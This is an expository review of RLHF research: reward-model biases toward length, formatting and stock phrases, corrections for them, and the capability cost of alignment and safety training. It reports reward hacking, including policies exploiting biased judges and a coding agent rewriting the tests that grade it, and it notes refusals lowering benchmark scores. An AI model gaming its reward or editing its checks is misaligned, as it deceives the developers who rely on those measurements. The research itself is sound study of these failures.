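In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack's preferences come from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues in which a model wrote the better and worse answers under different prompts.

Answers got longer in all three cases, and the reward models tended to score long answers higher. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. They also ran PPO with a formula in place of the reward model, giving the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length.

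| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO fell into the same length bins. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%.

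The last two columns are more worrying, because a formula that ignores content did as well as a model of human preferences. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight WebGPT answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Some of the extra length was probably useful, but the learned reward contributed very little beyond making answers longer.

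The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only slightly (always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of them), yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Most pairs were too hard for the reward model, which gave both answers nearly the same reward throughout training. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, labellers had preferred the longer answer. Most of its confident mistakes came from choosing the longer answer when labellers had preferred the shorter one.

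### Correcting evaluations for length

A judge that favours length also distorts comparisons between finished models. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benchmark is easy to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

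Their correction uses a regression to predict the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word has less effect than the one before. After fitting the formula, the researchers set Δℓ to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

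This narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking, and the largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction worked less well for other models. With the same two prompts, the older GPT-4's score ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it, a gap almost as wide. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove that the correction works, because Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers.

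### Lists, bold text and stock phrases

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to choose between answers that contained a particular kind of formatting and the same answers with it removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 87% and the version with a list 76%. Reward models varied widely, and one chose bold text 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4, and didn't share its preference for emojis and links.

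A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a dataset of about 70,000 comparisons, then added pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. DPO then made the language model use more lists and bold text, even with a reward model whose training data contained neither.

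Formatting isn't always a fault, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did most people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The training data again leaned only slightly towards jargon, and an answer containing it beat one without it 54.4% of the time.

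Stock phrases spread in a similar way. In their study of overused words such as "nuanced", Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the instruction-tuned Llama model used significantly more often than the base model. All but one were also more common in its output than in the human-written originals. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125 uses per million words. In one of the story-writing runs described in the previous section, Raychev and colleagues found that when the policy's rating was highest, 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

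Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model and four recent ones, including the top scorer on a major benchmark. They compared wrong solutions to school maths problems with two correct ones, a normal solution of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The old model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several of the new models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

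Other faults remained in all five reward models. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Their scores also depended on which language model's style an answer resembled. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Some benchmarks test for reliance on style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench uses a language model to rewrite each answer so that there are three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It then pairs every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one. A reward model that relies on style does well when the better answer is more elaborate and badly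 when it is plainer.

Even a well-designed test of a reward model can miss the errors that matter most in training, because test accuracy counts every pair equally while training favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model gives a huge bonus to a phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of test pairs contain the phrase in exactly one answer, and in half of those the answer with the phrase may be better anyway, so the flaw lowers test accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling will select an answer with the phrase 63% of the time, and reinforcement learning can make the phrase much more common.

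In two studies, a less accurate reward model produced a better policy. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from Stack until long and short answers won equally often. This lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with that model beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with successive versions of the same judge, and a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

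Benchmark scores can also stay flat when a reward model improves. A method described below reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest of Fein and colleagues' five models, but the average accuracy of all five on RewardBench 2, a standard test, barely changed.

### Separating style from quality

The simplest remedy is to penalise length during training. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and they also tried strengthening the KL penalty, skipping updates on very long answers, and rescaling the rewards. Some runs failed to train, and in the others answers still became longer than the SFT model's. Balancing the preference data worked well on Stack, but it left the WebGPT reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and made the RLCD policy worse. None of their remedies worked on all three datasets.

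Bharadwaj and colleagues added new training pairs instead of removing old ones. They used GPT-4o to rewrite rejected answers to include an unwanted feature, such as jargon, so that the feature became a sign of a worse answer. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 points, and disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people liked lists and the new data trained the models to penalize them. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards.

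Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged h over padded solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for length, p, scaled to have length 1. They then removed that direction before scoring:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

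For best-of-64 on maths problems, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had probably not reduced accuracy much there. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is well within 5 points, but the top five models on that benchmark span only 5 points.

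The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favor responses that agreed with the user, whether the user was right or wrong.

In a related approach, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the reward model two outputs and train one to capture the effect of length, so that the other can measure quality.

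Such methods only remove the biases that developers think to look for, and others can get worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after another team retrained it to remove several biases other than a preference for lists. That preference rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Ensembles and information bottlenecks

One remedy that doesn't require a list of known faults is to use several reward models together. Coste and colleagues, and separately Eisenstein and colleagues, showed in 2023 that this reduces over-optimisation. The models usually give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to strange ones. Suppose three models score one answer 3, 3 and 3, and another 6, 4 and −1. Both average 3, but a pessimistic rule takes the lowest score, so the first answer gets 3 and the second gets −1. A milder rule subtracts a penalty from the average that grows with the spread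 of the scores.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If longer answers win more often in the training data, every model trained on that data will probably score longer answers higher.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models doesn't reliably beat averaging the scores either, judging by *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared its own method with both kinds of ensemble, using GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts with a Mistral model, the method won 40% of comparisons and lost 20% against the averaging ensemble, but won 56% and lost 16% against the lowest-score ensemble. With Llama 2, the lowest-score ensemble did better against the method than the averaging ensemble did.

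Their method, called InfoRM, forces the reward model to discard most of what it knows about an answer before scoring it. If X is the answer, S a compressed representation of it and Y the labeller's choice, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

I(S;Y), the mutual information between S and Y, measures how much S reveals about the choice. The second term measures the information S retains about the answer that is unrelated to the choice, and λ sets how heavily that information is penalized. In practice, the model adds random noise to S, and training penalizes every detail that survives the noise, so keeping a detail improves the objective only if it helps predict preferences.

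Miao and colleagues also noticed that, in this compressed form, the answers GPT-4 identified as hacked looked very different from the SFT model's answers. They therefore added a penalty for answers far from the SFT model's, using a distance measure that gives more weight to directions in which the SFT model's answers hardly vary.

With Llama 2, InfoRM won 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons against an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%, with the rest tied. The ordinary model had no KL penalty, which made it especially prone to over-optimisation. With a KL penalty, it beat InfoRM on harmlessness prompts by 37.8% to 29.7% in a test using a Qwen model. When InfoRM had its own distance penalty, it led by 33.9% to 27.1% on harmlessness and 64.8% to 11.3% on helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and its bias towards formatting may have influenced these figures.

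The theory also has a gap, because a bottleneck discards only information that doesn't help predict labellers' choices. If labellers favour long answers, length helps predict those choices, so training favours keeping it.

### Updating the reward model during training

Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons helps, but it requires new human judgements. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) updated their reward model at every training step without new judgements. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as the text, so its input changes as the policy changes. After each step, it trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, as if a labeller had preferred the higher-scoring one. These updates take little computation because they change only the final scoring layer and a small component that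 reads the activations.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 28.4% to 34.5%, while the answers became slightly shorter. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The activations seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval score to 25.4%.

Huang and colleagues report that a reward model trained on its own judgements improved from 72.3% to 78.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is surprising, because such training should reinforce the model's mistakes. But GPT-4 labelled those comparisons, so any biases it shares with the reward model would go unnoticed. Part of the gain may also come from something other than better judgement. The training objective includes a term that spreads the scores of competing answers further apart. Using that term alone, with no preferred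 and rejected answers, still gave 31.5% on AlpacaEval, about half of the total improvement. Clearer differences between scores may have made the policy's training more effective even where the ranking stayed the same.

### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, instead of outputting a number. Reasoning can make it much more accurate. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts on stories, and its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.2%. Copying a larger model's reasoning raised accuracy only to 64.7%.

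As the previous section described, these reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than non-reasoning judges did. That result depends on a single gold model, which also answered without reasoning and may have favored the same kinds of stories as the non-reasoning judges. When a different model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, the non-reasoning judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show that either kind was better. The benefit of a larger judge was clearer, at least according to the original gold model. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a non-reasoning judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's peak rating by 231 points, equivalent to winning about 79% of comparisons.

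Giving the judge a written rubric doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training policies against judges biased towards particular wording or towards answers that praise themselves. The biased score kept climbing while an unbiased score stalled or fell. In two other settings the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance. With longer training, it might still have learned to exploit the bias.

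### What checkable rewards solve

For maths and code, developers can replace the learned judge with a program. Bold text, confident wording and length don't affect whether code passes a test suite, so the surface features in this section stop earning reward. This is probably the most effective remedy where it is available, as Wen and colleagues' results with a reward for correctness suggest.

However, a program checks only what someone wrote it to check. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that most verifiable rewards depend only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. A random guess on a four-option question earns full reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. Training can therefore reinforce invalid or invented reasoning along with the correct answer.

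Tests can also be too weak, as they were in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Adding more tests makes them harder to exploit. A coding agent with access to the test files can also rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues class this as a different kind of reward hacking, because the model changes the system that measures its work instead of the work itself. Blocking the agent's access to the tests prevents it from rewriting them, but it can still write a program that handles only the cases they cover.

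For many requests, such as writing a condolence letter, no program can decide whether the answer is good. Developers can check parts of the answer, like whether it stays within a word limit, but judging the rest still depends on labellers or on a model of their preferences.

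## How much capability does alignment training cost?

Training on preferences can also make a model worse at tasks that have little to do with them, such as translating French. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Askell and colleagues first studied it in a 2021 paper.

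Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned model. Some developers will skip alignment training if it makes a system noticeably less capable, and they will be most tempted to do so when the system is very capable.

Capability loss is usually measured as a model's benchmark score before alignment training minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages this difference over a set of benchmarks. The result depends on the baseline model. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, so their figures include any loss from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some later studies use a model that has already had SFT as the baseline, and so measure only the changes from later training.

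### What InstructGPT lost

These are the scores of the 175B models on four public tests, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
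| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Plain PPO scored about a third lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, more than a third lower on translation and over half lower on DROP. PPO-ptx, which mixes in pretraining text, avoided most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it hardly helped on DROP.

The picture changes when the prompt contains a few worked examples. This table gives the difference from GPT-3 in points, with GPT-3 getting the same examples:

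| Test | PPO, no examples | PPO, with examples | PPO-ptx, no examples | PPO-ptx, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −20.6 | −17.8 | −4.4 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −14.4 | −7.5 | −12.3 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −14.8 | −13.4 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | −3.8 | −3.2 | +2.6 | +2.9 |

When the prompt includes examples, InstructGPT's deficit to GPT-3 on DROP shrinks from 12 points to 2. The SFT model also trails GPT-3 without examples, but with them it scores 35.9 to GPT-3's 35.3. Both models can evidently still do the task, so their low scores without examples need another explanation.

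The scoring may be part of the reason. DROP uses F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a short target and penalizes extra words. For a sample question about which age group had the second most people, the target is "25 to 44". The reply "People aged 25 to 44 were the second largest group" is correct but would get only about half marks. A model trained to answer like an assistant may lose points this way until it is given examples of the terse style. Plain PPO's losses look more like a real drop in capability, because it stayed 18 points behind on SQuADv2 and 13 behind on translation even with examples.

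The difference between the SFT and PPO columns does not show how much reinforcement learning alone lowered the scores, because PPO started from a different supervised model, as the first section explained. In a run with the 1.3B model, scores at the start of training were above GPT-3's on both DROP and SQuADv2, while the SFT model of that size scored below GPT-3 on both. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx avoids this problem because they shared a starting point.

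Some scores also went up. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, GPT-3 got 56% right without examples and InstructGPT got 67%. (RTE has only 277 questions, so that is about 29 more correct answers.)

### Why pretraining text helped and a KL penalty did not

On the 1.3B model, a weight of 20 or more on PPO-ptx's pretraining term reversed the declines on DROP and SQuADv2. The team chose 27.8, which worked well at all three model sizes.

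A stronger KL penalty, which would be a simpler solution, didn't fully restore the two scores even when Ouyang and colleagues raised its weight β to 2.0, 100 times the default. It also lowered the reward a lot. It made little difference whether the penalty measured distance from the starting model or from GPT-3.

The likely explanation is that the two terms are computed on different text. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. Customers seldom asked for the kinds of things that DROP tests, so the penalty barely measures changes in how the model handles them. But the same weights handle both kinds of text, and an update that improves an advert can impair the handling of a passage about census data. The pretraining term is computed on a broad sample of text, so the objective falls at once if the model gets worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles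 or French.

Mixing pretraining text into alignment training slowed it down and did not fully protect the model's capabilities. Using eight pieces of pretraining text per episode doubled the training time. With four pieces, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, early results suggested that labellers would prefer the answers, but training took several times as long. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice the usual number of episodes, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

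Mixing in pretraining text also made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the 175B PPO model gave true and informative answers 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for PPO-ptx. The loss was larger in smaller models, from 57.4% to 46.4% at 6B and from 52.4% to 28.5% at 1.3B. The scoring was automatic, so the exact sizes of these losses are doubtful. But they may explain why the 1.3B InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3, since web text contains many common misconceptions and training a model to predict that text also trains it to repeat them.

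PPO-ptx similarly returned to the base model's behaviour on the bias tests. On the test about mechanics and pronouns, GPT-3 and PPO-ptx both had an entropy of 0.74 bits, while plain PPO had 0.62. Mixing in pretraining text seems to restore the base model's behaviour, including parts that a developer might have wanted to remove. The mix made little difference to which answers labellers preferred.

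### Averaging the weights

There is a much cheaper remedy. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took the weights of a model from before and after RLHF and averaged them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This is the old model when α = 0 and the new one when α = 1. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run.

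Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, which they first fine-tuned on chatbot conversations. For RLHF they mostly used repeated rounds of best-of-n, training the model on the highest-reward answers each time. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early would have seen some skills improve and others decline.

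Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and several other ways to limit forgetting. All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging had the best trade-off in nearly every case, usually keeping more of the old abilities for a given reward.

They also tried replaying pretraining text, much as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect the sample was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The comparison doesn't show how well averaging would have worked for InstructGPT, which used relatively more pretraining text and a far larger model.

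Lin and colleagues use simple classifiers to offer an explanation of why averaging two networks can help. Suppose that each model relies on n clues, m of them shared, and that any clue sometimes fails. The averaged model uses 2n − m clues, so a single failure does less harm. This only helps if both tasks can use the same kinds of clue, which is most plausible in a network's early layers, where any task needs a good representation of words. Averaging just those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The team then gave each part of the network its own α, which improved the trade-off further, including on the larger Mistral-7B.

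Another option is to include alignment material in pretraining, so that less has to change later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this also lowered average scores, by 2–4 percentage points across seven benchmarks, although knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. It considers the drop too small to rule the method out.

### Do larger models lose less?

The best-known evidence against a general alignment tax comes from Anthropic. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that, when the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. They called the improvement an alignment bonus. If the pattern is general, the tax mainly affected small models and should have faded as models grew.

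InstructGPT's own results don't follow that pattern. These are the points that plain PPO lost relative to a GPT-3 of the same size, again without examples:

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| DROP | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.4 |

The largest model's loss on SQuADv2 was the largest even as a share of GPT-3's score, so its higher starting score doesn't fully explain the loss. PPO-ptx shows no steady trend with size on SQuADv2, though its gain on HellaSwag grew with size. The two projects used different data and training settings, so size alone can't predict whether alignment training will lower or raise a model's scores.

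Recent reports are just as mixed. Preference training raised scores on reasoning tests for both Apertus and EngGPT2, as described earlier, but *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work by Munjal and colleagues in which base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. The paper also lists losses of variety and calibration, which the next section covers.

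Survey papers disagree about how to define the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming an unavoidable loss, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together each time. The second view is easier to defend, because defining a loss as inevitable doesn't make it so, and the gains on HellaSwag and RTE show that alignment training sometimes helps with other tasks.

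Canale's own study asks a related question, which is whether larger models take more work to align. It measured how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, and assumed that this grows with the number of parameters N as

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

If α is below 1, the computing needed for alignment grows more slowly than the model. Canale preregistered the analysis and ran it on seven Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, training a small add-on to each. α was −0.05 for reducing false answers and 0.48 for reducing answers that favour power-seeking and similar aims. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so these exponents imply that it needs about a fifth less computing for the first target and 11 times as much for the second. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify.

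These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of large models, because the largest ones already gave few false answers and so had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57. For both targets, the advantage of size also shrank towards the top of the size range.

These results don't measure how much capability the models lost. Canale used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, only as a check. A run counted as successful only if the model's score stayed within 2 points of where it began. The 0.5B model met the two targets in only one of six runs, because it lost capability as training corrected it. This is consistent with the idea that very small models lose more capability in alignment training. Canale also proposes measuring how much capability models of different sizes lose in reaching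 the same level of safety, which would answer the question directly, but the study didn't do this.

### Forgetting, format or refusal?

A lower score after alignment training can have at least three causes. The model may have lost knowledge or a skill because the training overwrote weights that supported it. It may give the right answer in a format that the scoring program doesn't accept. Or it may decline to answer. A developer needs to know the cause before choosing a fix, because training again on pretraining text won't help a model that writes "1" when the program accepts only "Item 1".

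*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests some simple checks for whether a model has forgotten an ability or training has only suppressed it. If the model has become worse at predicting pretraining text, it has probably forgotten things. If a few examples in the prompt restore its score on a task, the ability is still there but suppressed. By the second check, InstructGPT's decline on DROP was mostly suppression, but much of plain PPO's decline on SQuADv2 was not. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppressed abilities and treats forgetting as a separate problem, but most papers use the term for both.

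A small experiment shows that a scoring program can mistake a change in format for a loss of capability. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a form of DPO on preferences about company filings, and tested it on three tasks with 160 questions each. The extraction task was to give a company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and its date. Partway through training, measured accuracy on this task fell sharply to 61.6%, mostly because the model had changed how it wrote section names. When Yuan's program accepted "1" as well as "Item 1", accuracy was 98.8%.

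By the end of training, the losses differed enormously between tasks:

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | −0.6 |
| Writing a structured command for a search tool | −3.5 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | −30 |

These scores already allow for harmless differences in format. In the sorting task, format problems explain only some of the model's errors. The model had to answer with a bare label, while most of the preference data rewarded long analytical answers, which may be why it produced many invalid labels for a while. That problem went away, but the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising throughout.

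Yuan also avoided the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as evidence that a score was preserved, since a study with few test questions can easily miss a real loss. Yuan counted a score as preserved only if the data could rule out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. The extraction task met this standard, but the search-tool task didn't. Its average loss was under 5 points, but the data couldn't rule out a loss of 5 or more.

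The study covers one small model, and the training changed only 0.034% of its parameters, so the figures may not apply to InstructGPT. The study does show that relying on an average can mislead, since the three losses average 11 points but no task had a loss close to that.

Refusals are easy to detect by reading the answers, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers will score them as if the model lacked the knowledge. Test questions on medicine or computer security are the most likely to trigger refusals. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list refusals among several possible sources of the alignment tax, along with poor data, training settings and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes. They consider forgetting an important cause, but not the only one.

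### The safety tax on reasoning models

The question has come up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers first train them to reason and then often train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this refusal training affects a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on Qwen, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses: DirectRefusal, where every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, where the responses contain long reasoning.

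| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues tested two more models on GPQA alone, and DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of these models, LIMO32B, by 8 points without making it any safer.

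This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with no comparisons or reward model, so it can't show that preference training damages reasoning. The training data was also unusually narrow. The model saw only harmful requests for five passes, and with DirectRefusal it practised thinking very briefly every time. A model that has learned to think briefly will do badly at competition maths even if it has forgotten nothing.

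Later work supports that reading. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and its average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words and trained a fresh copy on those, the average fell only to 48.7%. That copy gave safe answers 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% after training on the original examples and 38.3% before any safety training. Both sets of examples had the same content, so most of the damage must have come from how the originals were written. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model start refusing, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests.

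Rewriting recovered only some of the lost capability. It helped much less with STAR-1, another set of safety examples, where it raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1%.

A different approach changes the training updates instead of the data. Each update moves the model's weights in some direction, and a direction that improves safety may also harm reasoning. Sun and colleagues use a small set of ordinary tasks to estimate which directions matter for general abilities, then remove any movement in those directions from every safety update. Their method works with both SFT and DPO, which is a form of preference training. They report that it raised the average gain for SFT followed by DPO from 34.0% to 42.7% on a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% on a Llama model. But that average mixes safety scores with general ones, so it doesn't show how much capability the method preserved.

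Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a gentler version during reinforcement learning. They compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r, and change the safety gradient only if the two conflict:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−3, 4) conflicts with it, so the formula replaces the safety gradient with (0, 4). A safety gradient of (3, 4) also helps with reasoning, so the formula leaves it unchanged, whereas the previous method would cut it to (0, 4) too. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the reasoning problems in the training data.

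The reward comes from GPT-4o, which grades the model's reasoning and answers on harmful requests, and the model practises maths, code and other problems at the same time. These are averages over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, for models that DeepSeek had trained to reason:

| Model | Before safety training | PPO with a simple safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
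| 7B | 65.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² left average capability scores almost unchanged while raising the 7B model's average safety score from 44 to 93. However, the 7B model did clearly worse on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where its score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The method also lowered the MMLU score of DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter R1 from 86.6 to 85.3.

The middle column shows that ordinary PPO, with nothing to protect reasoning, lowered scores by between 1 and 3.4 points. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured. The gradient formula seems to contribute only a little. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 instead of 93.1, and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7.

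Results for the safety dataset STAR-1 complicate the conclusion that fine-tuning on refusals reduces capability more than reinforcement learning does, because the loss varied widely between two studies. Xie and colleagues and the SAVeR² team both used MATH-500 to test 7-billion-parameter reasoning models after supervised training on STAR-1. The score fell from 81.4 to 54.3 in Xie and colleagues' study and from 92.8 to 90.4 in the SAVeR² study. The models differed, and the training settings probably did too.

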